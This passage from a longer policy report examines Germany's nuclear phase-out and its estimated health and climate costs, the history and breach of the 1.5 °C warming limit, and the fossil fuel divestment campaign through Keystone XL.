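A phase-out law and a Green party in government may not be enough to end nuclear power. Belgium's Greens helped pass such a law in 2003, but later governments extended the lives of some reactors, and parliament repealed the phase-out in 2025. Belgium got about half its electricity from nuclear power, roughly twice Germany's share. Germany was unusual in combining a strong anti-nuclear movement, a Green party that had governed, and a relatively manageable dependence on reactors. With so few countries to compare, it is hard to say how much each of these mattered.

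### What replaced the reactors

The published version of the study, by Jarvis and colleagues, estimates that the phase-out cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly through deaths from air pollution. It covers 2010 to 2019, according to *Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022). The 2020 working paper covered the years to 2017 and gave a higher estimate, $12.2 billion a year, but its calculations show clearly where such estimates come from.

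The researchers estimated how much electricity each power station would have generated if the closed reactors had kept running. They used a random forest, a machine learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. They trained it on about 4.5 million hourly records from 2015 to 2017 to predict a power station's output from electricity demand, fuel prices, weather and other conditions. They then simulated 2010 to 2017 twice, once with the closures and once with the closed reactors running at 80 percent of capacity on average, which left less demand for other power stations to meet.

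Jarvis and colleagues compared the two versions and found that nuclear output fell by 53.2 terawatt-hours a year (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). Output from hard coal rose by 28.5 terawatt-hours, net imports by 10.2 and gas by 8.3. Most of the remainder came from lignite, a dirtier kind of coal. The average wholesale electricity price rose by 3.9 percent.

In the researchers' main estimate, the extra coal caused about 1,100 deaths a year. They put a monetary value on these deaths using a "value of a statistical life" of $7.9 million, a standard measure based on how much people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death.

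| Yearly cost or saving | Calculation | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | About 1,100 × $7.9 million | 8.7 |
| Climate damage | 36.3 million tonnes of CO₂ × $50 | 1.8 |
| More expensive electricity production and imports | Difference between the two versions | 1.6 |
| Illness from air pollution | Published health estimates | 0.2 |
| Lower accident risk and less nuclear waste | 53.2 terawatt-hours × about $3 million | −0.2 |
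| **Total** | | **12.2** |

The rounded figures in the table add up to 12.1. The total falls to $6.4 billion if a life is valued at $3 million, one of the lowest estimates for Germany. The researchers also estimated deaths using air pollution monitors near power stations. The cost of deaths by this method was $4.3 billion, about half the main estimate, but it covered only people living within 20 kilometres of a power station.

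These uncertainties are large, but they probably do not reverse the conclusion. The working paper calculates how likely a Fukushima-scale accident would have to be for the exit to pay for itself. Assuming that the phase-out costs $12 billion a year for 21 years, or about $250 billion, and that an accident would cost $750 billion, the chance of an accident in Germany during those years would have to be one in three. Even at €3 billion a year, the low end of the published range, the chance would have to be roughly one in ten. The paper cites estimates of the worldwide accident rate that imply a chance of about 1 percent or less for Germany's reactors.

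A very cautious government might still give up nuclear power to avoid a small risk of catastrophe. Supporters of the exit can also argue that money is a poor measure of the harm of losing a region to contamination or leaving waste to later generations. But those arguments must also account for the deaths from coal, which were much more certain.

### Disputes over the counterfactual

Supporters of the exit often point out that German coal output did not rise after 2011. This is compatible with the study. Renewable capacity more than doubled between 2010 and 2017, and according to the study, this growth would have replaced coal instead of nuclear power if the reactors had kept running.

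A harder objection to answer is that Germany might have built fewer wind turbines and solar panels without the exit. It raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 30 to 35 percent after Fukushima. The working paper tested a case in which the exit led to an extra 30 terawatt-hours of renewable electricity a year by the end of the period. The cost fell from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. For the objection to succeed, the exit would need to have increased renewable electricity by much more than that.

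The assumption that the closed reactors would have run at 80 percent of capacity is more questionable. Two of the eight reactors closed in 2011, Krümmel and Brunsbüttel, had been offline almost continuously since 2007 after technical faults. They made up about a quarter of the capacity lost that year. If they would have stayed offline anyway, the assumption overstates how much electricity generation was lost because of the exit.

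The study compares the exit with a world in which the reactors closed in 2011 kept operating, so it estimates the cost of having a phase-out at all. Most of those reactors would have had to close within a few years under the 2002 law. Compared with that law, Merkel's decision to return quickly to a phase-out after Fukushima cost less than the study's estimate.

The estimate of climate damage may be too high, because the European Union caps total emissions from power stations and large factories. Extra coal burned in Germany could therefore mean lower emissions elsewhere in Europe. The cap has become less rigid since 2018, but it still makes the net effect on the climate harder to calculate. It does not reduce the harm that the extra coal does to people who live near German coal plants.

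More ambitious counterfactuals are less reliable. Jan Emblemsvåg's *What if Germany had invested in nuclear power?* (2024) compares German energy policy since 2002 with a policy of keeping existing reactors and building new ones, and concludes that the nuclear policy would have reduced both spending and emissions. Wietschel, Breitschopf and colleagues dispute this in *Critical response to the scientific article*. There is good reason to be sceptical about the new reactors in particular, because those built in Finland and France over the same period opened more than a decade late and far over budget. Keeping existing reactors open would not have carried that risk.

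WePlanet, which campaigns for nuclear power, gives the highest totals. Its report *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) attributes 950 million tonnes of CO₂ and 24,000 premature deaths to the exit by March 2026. Over 15 years, the working paper's yearly averages would add up to about 545 million tonnes and 16,500 deaths. The later closures explain some of the difference, but WePlanet's figures also depend on how much of the lost nuclear electricity was replaced by coal.

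The exit therefore probably harmed the climate, though how much is uncertain. Few campaigners in the 1970s were thinking about carbon dioxide, so opposing nuclear power would not have seemed to conflict with protecting the environment. A 1980 book by the Öko-Institut, a research institute with roots in the anti-nuclear movement, popularised the word *Energiewende*, or energy transition. It proposed replacing oil and uranium, but still relied heavily on domestic coal. The Greens later made climate change one of their main concerns, but still put closing nuclear plants before closing coal plants. Germany did not set an end date for coal until 2020, when it chose 2038.

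### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

Germans supported the exit for a long time. In a 2015 survey cited by Deschenes, 81 percent were in favour. He suggests that people can easily picture a nuclear accident but struggle to trace any one death to a coal plant. The energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed public opinion. As the last reactors closed in April 2023, 59 percent told the pollster Infratest dimap that the exit was wrong. In a 2025 Innofact survey, 55 percent wanted Germany to return to nuclear power. The surveys asked different questions, so these numbers may overstate the fall in support.

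Friedrich Merz, the CDU chancellor since May 2025, shares some of this regret. According to Life.ru, a Russian news site, he told the broadcaster ARD in August 2026 that the hasty closures were partly responsible for high electricity prices. The working paper's estimate of a 3.9 percent increase only partly supports his claim, though it does not cover the last closures or the 2022 crisis, when gas was the main cause of the price surge. Merz governs with the SPD, and their 2025 coalition agreement did not include a return to nuclear power.

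Pressure for a return to nuclear power has grown. Taiwan's Central News Agency reports that the far-right Alternative for Germany proposed restarting reactors in March 2026, while veterans of the anti-nuclear movement rejected any return. Euronews' *Kernenergie* (2026) reports that in November an expert council at the think tank R21 also called for a larger role for nuclear power.

Germany's example has also lost some of its appeal abroad. In 2024 a representative of a Spanish clean energy trade association still cited Germany as the example for Spain to follow in closing its reactors, according to Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026). Parties that favour nuclear power won Spain's election in November 2026, though energy was not the main issue.

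### Could Germany restart its reactors?

In June 2026 a group of former nuclear plant managers and other experts wrote to Merz that the recently closed reactors could technically run again. World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) describes a report they relied on, by the consultancy Radiant Energy Group and the pro-nuclear association Nuklearia. The report claims that owners could modernise up to 14 reactors and produce electricity cheaply enough to attract investors without subsidies. *Rückkehr zur Atomkraft*, a commentary on the German site News.de, accepts that much is technically possible but predicts that the costs of a restart would exceed the benefits.

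In their letter, the managers concede that the utilities have no interest in restarting reactors under current rules, and the utilities' executives have said much the same. The companies have spent years dismantling the plants, and in October 2025 demolition crews blew up the two cooling towers at Gundremmingen. A restart would need a change in the law, new permits, fuel, trained staff and an owner willing to risk a later government closing the reactors again. For the owners, that last risk stems directly from the reversals of 2010 and 2011.

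The exit did not ban the whole nuclear industry. Urenco, which is partly owned by the German utilities E.ON and RWE, still enriches uranium for foreign reactors at a plant in Gronau. taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (2026) reports that the two utilities no longer have a use for Urenco because of the exit, and that the federal government wants a stake, apparently in part for military purposes.

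Germany's ban on nuclear power is still in force, though it no longer has majority support in the polls. Germany could repeal the ban, as Belgium did with its own, but it has already dismantled much of what it would need to restart its plants. The restart report assumes that dismantling will stop in January 2027. It argues that even heavily dismantled plants could return to service, but that every delay adds to the repairs they would need.

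## The 1.5 °C warming limit

Small island states spent years asking the rest of the world to keep global warming below 1.5 °C, measured from the late nineteenth century. In 2015 they got the number into the Paris Agreement, the main international climate treaty. In 2026 the United Nations acknowledged that the world would exceed 1.5 °C. Governments led this campaign, whereas protesters had led those against nuclear tests and reactors. Meeting the limit would mean ending nearly all carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions within a few decades, so although it was not a ban, it required far more than the islands' allies were offering.

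### From Copenhagen to Paris

By 2009 the European Union and other large economies favoured a limit of 2 °C. The Alliance of Small Island States, which has 39 members, argued that its lowest-lying countries might not survive that much warming. Campaigners summed up its demand for a 1.5 °C limit as "1.5 to stay alive", and more than 100 countries supported that limit by the Copenhagen climate conference in December.

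The conference was a failure for them. The United States, China and a few other large countries drafted a short, non-binding accord that set 2 °C as its goal. It mentioned 1.5 °C only as something to consider in a review by 2015. Tuvalu's negotiator, Ian Fry, compared the aid on offer to thirty pieces of silver. Several countries objected to the accord, so the conference "took note" of it instead of adopting it.

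The promised review helped the islands. Between 2013 and 2015 government delegates questioned scientists in a series of meetings, and the final report advised governments to treat 2 °C as an upper limit, not a safe level of warming. Before the Paris conference of December 2015, Tony de Brum, the Marshall Islands' foreign minister, also met privately with ministers from rich and poor countries. They became the High Ambition Coalition, which eventually included the European Union, the United States, Brazil and dozens of African, Caribbean and Pacific states. Countries that opposed the lower number, such as Saudi Arabia, ended up in a small minority.

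Article 2 of the Paris Agreement commits governments to "holding" warming to "well below 2°C" and to "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5 °C. The treaty therefore uses weaker wording for the limit the island states wanted than for the one their moderate allies wanted.

This wording required little of the larger countries at the time. Most had already submitted national climate plans and did not have to revise them to fit 1.5 °C, much as members of Congress could vote for a nuclear freeze and still fund the MX missile. The United States also obtained a statement that the treaty's article on climate damage gave no basis for liability or compensation. But the conference asked the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, for a report on 1.5 °C, and that report turned 1.5 °C into a much more demanding target.

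### What the IPCC reported in 2018

The IPCC published its special report in October 2018. It compared the effects of 1.5 °C and 2 °C of warming, and the cuts in emissions that each limit would require:

| | 1.5 °C | 2 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of tropical coral reefs | 70 to 90% | More than 99% |
| Arctic summers without sea ice | About one a century | At least one a decade |
| Cut in CO₂ emissions by 2030, from 2010 | About 45% | About 25% |
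| Net zero CO₂ emissions | Around 2050 | Around 2070 |

Net zero means that people remove as much CO₂ from the atmosphere as they emit. The report brought the date for reaching it forward by about 20 years for anyone aiming for the 1.5 °C limit. Campaigners could also demand "net zero by 2050" from a single government or company, which they couldn't do with a global temperature.

Journalists counted the years from 2018 to 2030 and said that the world had "12 years" to prevent a catastrophe. The IPCC's report had not predicted a sudden disaster in 2030, and some of the scientists who wrote it criticised the slogan.

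### How a carbon budget works

A carbon budget is the total amount of CO₂ that people can still emit before warming reaches a given limit. Scientists can calculate one because warming rises roughly in proportion to all the CO₂ that humans have ever emitted. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts the remaining budget for 1.5 °C at 150 billion tonnes, and expects emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026:

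150 ÷ 43.3 ≈ 3.5 years

This assumes that emissions stay constant and then stop all at once. If they fell in a straight line to zero, they would average half their current level, so the budget would last twice as long, or about seven years.

In September 2026, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) used a smaller budget, estimating that the world could emit 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026 (Anderson 2026, *World Has No Realistic Path to Meet 1.5ºC Warming Target, UN Declares*). Staying within that budget would require emissions to fall steadily to zero by 2031. Modest differences between estimates now matter a good deal because so little of the budget remains. A difference of 20 billion tonnes is almost half a year of emissions.

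The same arithmetic roughly explains the 2050 date. In 2018 the IPCC estimated that the world could emit another 580 billion tonnes of CO₂ and still have an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C. Emissions were about 42 billion tonnes a year, so the budget would have lasted nearly 14 years at a constant rate. If emissions had instead fallen in a straight line to zero, it would have lasted nearly 28 years, until around 2045. The IPCC's scenarios reached net zero slightly later because they generally included steeper early cuts and some removal of CO₂ from the air.

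### Targets, courts and companies

National targets followed quickly. Britain made net zero by 2050 a legal requirement in 2019. The same year, New Zealand passed a law whose stated purpose is to limit warming to 1.5 °C. The European Union adopted a binding 2050 target in 2021. But China chose 2060 and India 2070, which fit a higher warming limit better.

Courts have also used the number, with mixed results:

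- In March 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the country's climate law left too much of the burden to the years after 2030. It relied on a national carbon budget, though one calculated for 1.75 °C. The government then moved its target for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.
- In May 2021 a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45 percent by 2030, drawing on the IPCC's scenarios. An appeal court overturned the order in 2024 because it found no agreed percentage that applied to an individual company.
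- In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland, partly because the government had not worked out a national carbon budget or anything equivalent.

The International Court of Justice gave the limit its strongest legal backing in July 2025, in an advisory opinion requested after a campaign led by Vanuatu, a Pacific island state. The court described 1.5 °C as the "agreed primary temperature goal" of the Paris Agreement, partly because governments had repeatedly resolved at later climate conferences to pursue the lower limit. It also held that national plans must be able to make an adequate contribution to the goal. Advisory opinions are not binding, but the islands had got the UN's highest court to recognise a secondary aim of the agreement as its main one.

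Companies adopted the limit through the Science Based Targets initiative, which assesses corporate climate plans. Since July 2022, the initiative has required near-term targets for a company's own operations and energy use to be consistent with 1.5 °C, which typically means cutting emissions by 4.2 percent of their starting level each year. But the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a group of large banks, dropped its requirement to align lending with 1.5 °C in April 2025 and closed that October.

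### Passing the limit

The year 2024 was the first calendar year above 1.5 °C, at about 1.55 °C according to the World Meteorological Organization. El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, had raised temperatures that year. A single year above 1.5 °C does not breach the Paris limit, which scientists judge by an average over about 20 years. On that basis, PBS News' *Global warming will exceed 1.5-degree limit, UN says in report* (2026) puts warming at 1.4 °C. Anderson gives the current rate as about a quarter of a degree per decade. At that rate, warming would reach 1.5 °C in about four years, close to the result of the carbon budget calculation.

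According to PBS News, UN officials kept saying the limit was within reach after experts had concluded that it was not. In November 2025 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that a temporary overshoot was inevitable and would begin by the early 2030s, according to Global Issues' *Deliver Emission Cuts, or Risk Locking the World Into ‘Catastrophic Warming’* (2025). An overshoot is a period above the limit before temperatures come back down. In September 2026 UNEP published a report on how to keep the overshoot small.

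Its annual Emissions Gap Report in October compared what countries have promised with what the limit requires. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) and a UNEP summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) give the cuts in greenhouse gas emissions from 2025 levels:

| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for the smallest overshoot of 1.5 °C still possible | 18% | 45% |
| Needed to stay below 2 °C | 11% | 24% |
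| New national plans, if governments carry them out in full | 5 to 8% | 11 to 15% |

In UNEP's best case, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8 °C around mid-century. Current policies would lead to 2.8 °C by 2100, and national plans to 2.6 °C, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*.

UNEP also now measures the gap against a scenario in which warming exceeds 1.5 °C and returns to it by 2100. By that measure, plans for 2035 fall short by 16 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases, compared with 25 billion under the old scenario, which kept any overshoot below 0.1 °C. The change is reasonable because the old scenario assumed cuts from 2020 that never happened, but it reduced the measured gap by more than a third without any government promising further cuts.

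Governments have not jointly acknowledged the overshoot. A draft decision for the COP31 climate conference in Antalya, the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), expressed "deep concern" that peak warming would exceed 1.5 °C, but the conference ended on 22 November without adopting it. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) blames the European Union, which had threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels.

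### Did the target raise ambition?

Supporters argue that the limit achieved a great deal even though the world will miss it. Bill Hare, who runs the think tank Climate Analytics, says the Paris Agreement "helped steer countries' policies and public expectations" (quoted in e-mc2.gr, *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*). His organisation has long advised small island states, so he is defending a goal he worked for. But UNEP also credits the agreement with a key role in lowering projected warming (reported in Balkan Green Energy News, *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer*, 2025).

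The size of the improvement depends on the starting point. The COP31 draft claimed that national plans had reduced expected warming from more than 4 °C before Paris to about 2.6 °C. But Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* gives the earlier projections as 3 to 3.5 °C, which would make the improvement as little as 0.4 °C. Growth in greenhouse gas emissions has certainly slowed, from an average of 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 percent a year since.

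It is harder to show that the lower limit caused any of this. Solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts of 2015, largely because they became cheap. The Global Carbon Project finds that half of the emissions avoided through renewable energy and electric vehicles are in China, which aims to reach net zero ten years later than the IPCC's date for 1.5 °C. A treaty that mentioned only 2 °C might therefore have produced much of the same progress.

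The lower limit had more effect on the dates and legal standards that governments adopted. Without 1.5 °C in the treaty, the IPCC would probably not have written its 2018 report. A 2 °C goal implied net zero around 2070, but many rich countries chose 2050, which is good evidence that the islands' demand mattered. Its effect on emissions will depend on whether those countries meet their targets.

### How people respond to deadlines

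Critics feared that slogans like "12 years" would make people despair. *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action*, from the University of Central Florida, describes how Patrice Kohl and Neil Stenhouse tested this on more than 1,000 Americans. One group read a news article that gave a deadline for action, a second read an article that mentioned the deadline and then refuted it, and a third read nothing. There was no sign of despair. Both articles strengthened people's belief that they could do something about climate change, but only the deadline article increased support for making it a government priority. Since the third group read nothing, some of the effect may have come simply from reading about climate change.

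Deadlines also attract attention. Özlem Tetik and David Faro found that a headline giving the time left drew 25 percent more engagement than one giving a fixed year, according to London Business School's *What people need to hear to grasp urgency of climate change*. But attention does not necessarily lead to action. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* tested 11 kinds of message and exercise on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Gloomy messages increased people's willingness to share climate information the most, but none of the 11 increased the effort people put into a task that paid for tree planting, and about half reduced it.

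Some evidence supports the critics. In *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, people who saw doom-laden headlines as more manipulative had slightly weaker intentions to act. The researchers think the headlines may have discouraged them, but people who did not want to act may also have been quicker to distrust the headlines. In *Distrust and reflexive impotence in the net zero transition*, members of a citizens' panel tended to become more pessimistic as they learned about climate policy, apparently because they thought only the state could deliver net zero and did not trust it to do so. The panel was too small to test that link statistically.

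All these studies concern deadlines that had not yet passed, so they offer little evidence of what happens when one does. IASS Potsdam (2025), a German research institute, warns that climate policy could lose its credibility if the world fails to meet the limit. But many people may barely notice if the limit is missed. Kenny and Geese (2025) asked 100 British members of parliament when global emissions had to peak to keep 1.5 °C possible, and the great majority thought there was more time than the IPCC had said. Surveys found that the public in Britain, Canada, Chile and Germany knew similarly little. In an undated British poll, Ipsos' *1 in 4 believe global average temperatures are likely to be limited*, 41 percent already thought the world was unlikely to meet the limit, and 26 percent thought it likely.

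Companies offer a more direct test, because many set emissions targets for 2020. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, traced 1,041 of these companies. Nine percent missed their targets, and another 31 percent had targets that disappeared. The media covered only three of the failures, and share prices did not react significantly. The main problem was indifference, which lets companies announce targets without much risk. A global limit gets far more attention, so breaching it may still do more damage to trust.

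### Overshoot and carbon removal

Another criticism is that a target nobody expects to meet on time encourages governments to rely on technology that barely exists. The more CO₂ a plan removes later in the century, the less it has to cut emissions now. UNEP's scenario for returning to 1.5 °C requires removing and permanently storing about 320 billion tonnes of CO₂, more than seven years of current emissions. UNEP says it is uncertain whether the world can do this.

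The Global Carbon Project calculates that newer methods of removing CO₂, such as machines that filter it from the air, remove less in a year than fossil fuels emit in 30 minutes, which is about two million tonnes. New forests remove far more, but only enough to offset around half of the emissions from permanent deforestation.

Climate scientists disagree about how to discuss the overshoot. Carbon Brief's *Overshoot* reports that Joeri Rogelj of Imperial College London calls it "managing failure" and thinks that admitting the failure is essential. Hare accepts that the overshoot is now inevitable, but he says in Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) that UNEP's September report paid too little attention to solutions and mentioned phasing out fossil fuels only in passing. He believes that the strongest possible emissions cuts could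 still bring warming well below 1.5 °C by 2100. In UNEP's own best scenario, the chance of returning to 1.5 °C by then is only about even. Even if temperatures later fell, the islands would not regain land they had already lost to the sea.

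## Fossil fuel divestment and keeping reserves in the ground

From 2012, American climate campaigners demanded that companies leave most of the world's known coal, oil and gas in the ground, and asked universities, churches and pension funds to sell their shares in the industry. These demands were more direct than a limit on warming, which does not specify which fuels people must stop burning or who must stop selling them. Campaigners helped stop Keystone XL, a large pipeline, and in 2023 the world's governments agreed to move away from fossil fuels. But divestment probably had little effect on the companies' finances, and several American states punished banks and fund managers for supposedly boycotting oil.

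### From emissions to extraction

In 2009 and 2010 most large American environmental groups campaigned for a bill to cap emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The House passed it, but the Senate never voted on it. Such a cap limits CO₂ emissions and lets the market decide which fuels stay underground, whereas a ban on extraction stops the fuel at its source. A ban also gives campaigners a visible opponent, because a mine or pipeline has a specific owner and location.

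The writer Bill McKibben and a group of students founded the climate group 350.org in 2008. In 2012 it asked institutions to immediately stop buying shares and bonds in fossil fuel companies, and to sell those they owned within five years. According to Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury (2013), in *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign*, the campaign wanted companies and governments to leave fossil fuels in the ground, but it also hoped to win laws such as a ban on further drilling or a carbon tax. Many moderates already wanted a carbon tax. But while McKibben called the fossil fuel industry "Public Enemy Number One", they wanted controls on carbon across the economy without treating any one industry as the enemy.

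### McKibben's arithmetic

McKibben set out his case in *Rolling Stone* in July 2012, using three numbers that the Center for Global Development's *Terrifying New Math and Old Politics* (2012) summarises:

- 2 °C, the warming limit in the Copenhagen Accord
- 565 billion tonnes, the CO₂ that people could still emit by 2050 with a reasonable hope of staying below that limit
- 2,795 billion tonnes, the CO₂ that would result from burning all the proven reserves of fossil fuel companies and oil-producing states

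2,795 ÷ 565 ≈ 4.9

The world's proven reserves held almost five times as much fuel as it could burn within the carbon budget, so about 80 percent would have to stay underground. Fossil fuel emissions were about 32 billion tonnes a year, and at that rate the budget would last less than 18 years.

Coal accounted for about 65 percent of the CO₂ that burning the reserves would release. But the oil and gas alone would release roughly 980 billion tonnes, so giving up coal completely would not have been enough. This weakened the case many moderates made for gas as a safe replacement for coal.

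McKibben's arithmetic shows how much fuel has to stay in the ground and is a strong argument against burning everything, but it does not show that governments should ban extraction instead of taxing emissions. A strict cap or a high enough carbon tax would leave the same amount unburned. Proven reserves include only fuel that companies can extract profitably at current prices, so a carbon tax would shrink them.

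Divestment also has a weakness because universities can sell shares only in listed companies. The 200 largest listed coal, oil and gas companies held reserves equal to about 745 billion tonnes of CO₂, or 27 percent of the total. Governments and unlisted companies owned most of the rest.

### Starving companies of capital

Divestment could hurt a company by making it more expensive to raise money. When investors sell, the share price has to fall far enough to attract other buyers. The company must then offer a higher return on new investment, so some projects stop being worthwhile.

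*The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) calculates how much divestment changes companies' cost of capital. The effect depends on how much of the market the divesting investors own, how many companies they avoid, and how closely the returns of those "dirty" companies follow the returns of "clean" ones. Socially conscious investors owned less than 2 percent of the American stock market and avoided about a quarter of companies. Clean and dirty shares rose and fell together so closely that a slightly higher return was enough to get other investors to swap one for the other. Divestment raised the cost of capital by only 0.44 basis points (0.0044 of a percentage point), or $440,000 a year on $10 billion of investment.

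A textbook version of the model shows why the figure is so small. If clean and dirty shares are equally volatile, divestment raises the return that dirty shares must offer by roughly:

risk premium × (1 − correlation) × 2 × dirty share × [divesting share ÷ (1 − divesting share)]

The risk premium is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets. With plausible values of 6 percent for the risk premium and 0.93 for the correlation, the effect is about 0.43 basis points. If 80 percent of the market divested, the term in square brackets would rise from 0.02 to 4, and the effect would be 84 basis points. This fits Berk and van Binsbergen's conclusion that divesting investors would need to own more than 80 percent of the market to make a significant difference.

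They also found little effect on share prices when companies entered or left an index of socially responsible firms that the largest social index fund tracks. Divestment could even weaken shareholder pressure on a company, because the people who sell give up their votes and probably care more about the climate than the people who buy.

The sums involved were small too. Ansar and colleagues estimated that university endowments and public pension funds held $12 trillion, of which 2 to 5 percent, or $240 billion to $600 billion, was in oil and gas shares. By September 2017, 749 institutions with $5.53 trillion had joined the campaign, according to *The McKibben effect* (Roberts 2017). Such widely quoted totals count everything the institutions own. If 2 to 5 percent of that was in fossil fuel shares, those shares would have been worth about $110 billion to $280 billion, spread over many companies.

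Ansar and colleagues thought coal companies were more vulnerable than oil companies, since they make up a small part of the market and their shares trade less easily. They also advised campaigners to pressure large banks, because they thought loans would be easier to cut off than investment in shares. Berk and van Binsbergen's model covers shares, so it does not rule out an effect through lending.

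### Stigma

Campaigners also hoped to take away what 350.org called the industry's "social license". If an industry becomes shameful, politicians may avoid it, graduates may not want to work for it, and investors may expect stricter laws. Even investors with no moral objection would then pay less for its shares, because they would expect lower profits. This could happen even if the divesting institutions owned little of the market.

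Ansar and colleagues considered stigma the more serious threat to the industry. They reviewed earlier campaigns, including those against tobacco and companies in apartheid South Africa, and found that almost all had won restrictive laws. Campaigners typically began with churches and public health bodies, then won over well-known universities and cities, and finally reached the wider market. They did this without moving much money. Over three decades, only about 80 of the more than 1,000 institutions that might have divested from tobacco shares did so substantially.

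We cannot tell from the history whether divestment produced the laws, because the same public anger could have led to both. Regulation also encouraged divestment. In the mid-1990s, some American pension funds sold their tobacco shares partly because the government had moved towards stricter regulation, which made the shares riskier. Ansar and colleagues did not expect stigma to destroy the fossil fuel industry. They predicted that companies would find ways to dilute the stigma and that a few, probably in coal, would become scapegoats.

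Some evidence suggests that publicity affected share prices more than the sales themselves did. *Voice Through Divestment*, by Becht, Pajuste and Toniolo, found that when divestment pledges spread widely online, the shares of all high emitters fell, including those of companies whose shares nobody had pledged to sell. This is compatible with Berk and van Binsbergen's result, since a pledge can change what investors expect from governments without changing the supply of capital. Attention to the pledges peaked as investors began to demand higher returns from heavy emitters, and before many companies adopted net-zero targets. This timing suggests that publicity played a part, but the Paris Agreement and the falling cost of renewable energy could also have changed investors' expectations.

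### Did divestment change the climate debate?

The best-known evidence for a positive radical flank effect in climate politics comes from Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman, two American management researchers. They studied what happened to moderate ideas after McKibben introduced a more radical one. According to the University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate*, they collected about 42,000 articles on climate change published in 300 newspapers between 2011 and 2015.

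They used software to map the people, organisations and issues in the articles as a network, then measured how central each was using a method based on eigenvectors. With this method, an issue scores highly if it has strong links to other high-scoring issues, so a frequent topic at the edge of the debate can score lower than a rarer one with strong links to the central issues.

Schifeling and Hoffman first tracked mentions of McKibben, 350.org and divestment, then examined how the demand became separate from the people who made it, and finally looked at how the rest of the debate changed. They classed denial of climate change as conservative, policies such as a carbon tax as liberal, and the abolition of fossil fuels as radical.

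Until mid-2012, liberal and conservative issues were about equally central, and radical issues were marginal. Over the following months, radical and liberal issues both became much more central. Their centrality fell between late 2014 and mid-2015 but stayed above its starting level. Liberal issues' scores rose by 97 percent on average, and the carbon tax's score rose by 134 percent.

The researchers' article in The Conversation, *How Bill McKibben’s radical idea of fossil-fuel divestment transformed the climate debate*, also reports that financial versions of the idea spread. Business newspapers wrote about "unburnable carbon" and "stranded assets", meaning reserves and equipment that lose their value because nobody can use them. Investors, insurers and the governor of the Bank of England took up the subject. Naomi Klein's 2014 book *This Changes Everything*, which attacked capitalism itself,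 had much less effect on the debate. The researchers suggest that a radical idea spreads if mainstream institutions can translate it into their own terms.

The study shows that the debate changed, but is much weaker evidence that McKibben changed it. Liberal and radical issues rose at the same time, as they would if another cause had lifted both. Hurricane Sandy flooded New York in October 2012, President Obama won re-election a week later, and in 2013 he announced new limits on emissions from power stations. Severe weather and "carbon pollution", Obama's phrase for those emissions, were among the issues that moved towards the centre. The researchers had no comparable debate without a divestment campaign, so they could not separate the campaign's effect from the effects of these events.

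Some of the increase from 2011 may also have been a recovery from the low point after the cap-and-trade bill failed. Newspapers had covered cap-and-trade heavily in 2009 and 2010, while Congress was considering it, although Hoffman said that few journalists had been writing about it or stranded assets before McKibben.

The translation is also in doubt. *Global Warming's Terrifying New Math*, a University of Washington teaching handout, notes that British financial analysts had published the calculation first. They belonged to the Carbon Tracker Initiative, whose 2011 report had "unburnable carbon" in its title. McKibben therefore popularised an idea that came from finance, which may be why financiers found it easy to accept. Klein's book also came out just before the slump in attention, so the comparison with her is hard to interpret.

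Finally, centrality measures attention, not approval. An article attacking a carbon tax would still connect it to the rest of the debate. The study did not measure support for moderate groups, the subject of the radical flank effect, or whether any policy passed. Congress did not adopt a carbon tax, and voters in Washington, a more liberal state than most, rejected one in 2016 and 2018. Roberts adds that the American debate was unusual because one of the two main parties denied the problem, and that the study ended before Donald Trump's election.

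### Keystone XL

The campaign against Keystone XL turned the general demand into an argument over one pipeline. The Canadian company TransCanada, later TC Energy, proposed it in 2008 to carry oil from Alberta's oil sands towards refineries in Texas. Extracting that oil takes a lot of energy, and campaigners argued that a pipeline would commit the United States to buying the oil for decades. In 2011 the police arrested more than 1,200 people at sit-ins that McKibben had helped to organise outside the White House.

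| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| November 2015 | Obama rejects the pipeline |
| March 2017 | Trump approves it |
| November 2018 | A Montana court halts the project until the government completes its environmental review |
| March 2019 | Trump issues a new permit |
| April 2020 | Construction begins, but ten days later the Montana court cancels a water permit it needs |
| January 2021 | Biden revokes Trump's permit on his first day in office |
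| June 2021 | TC Energy cancels the project |

The protests probably affected the outcome. In 2010 Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said she was inclined to approve the pipeline, which Canada's regulator had already approved. Climate also clearly mattered to the American decision. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Keystone XL Pipeline* (2018) notes that when Trump's officials approved the project, they reused much of the text of Obama's rejection but dropped its section on climate and foreign policy.

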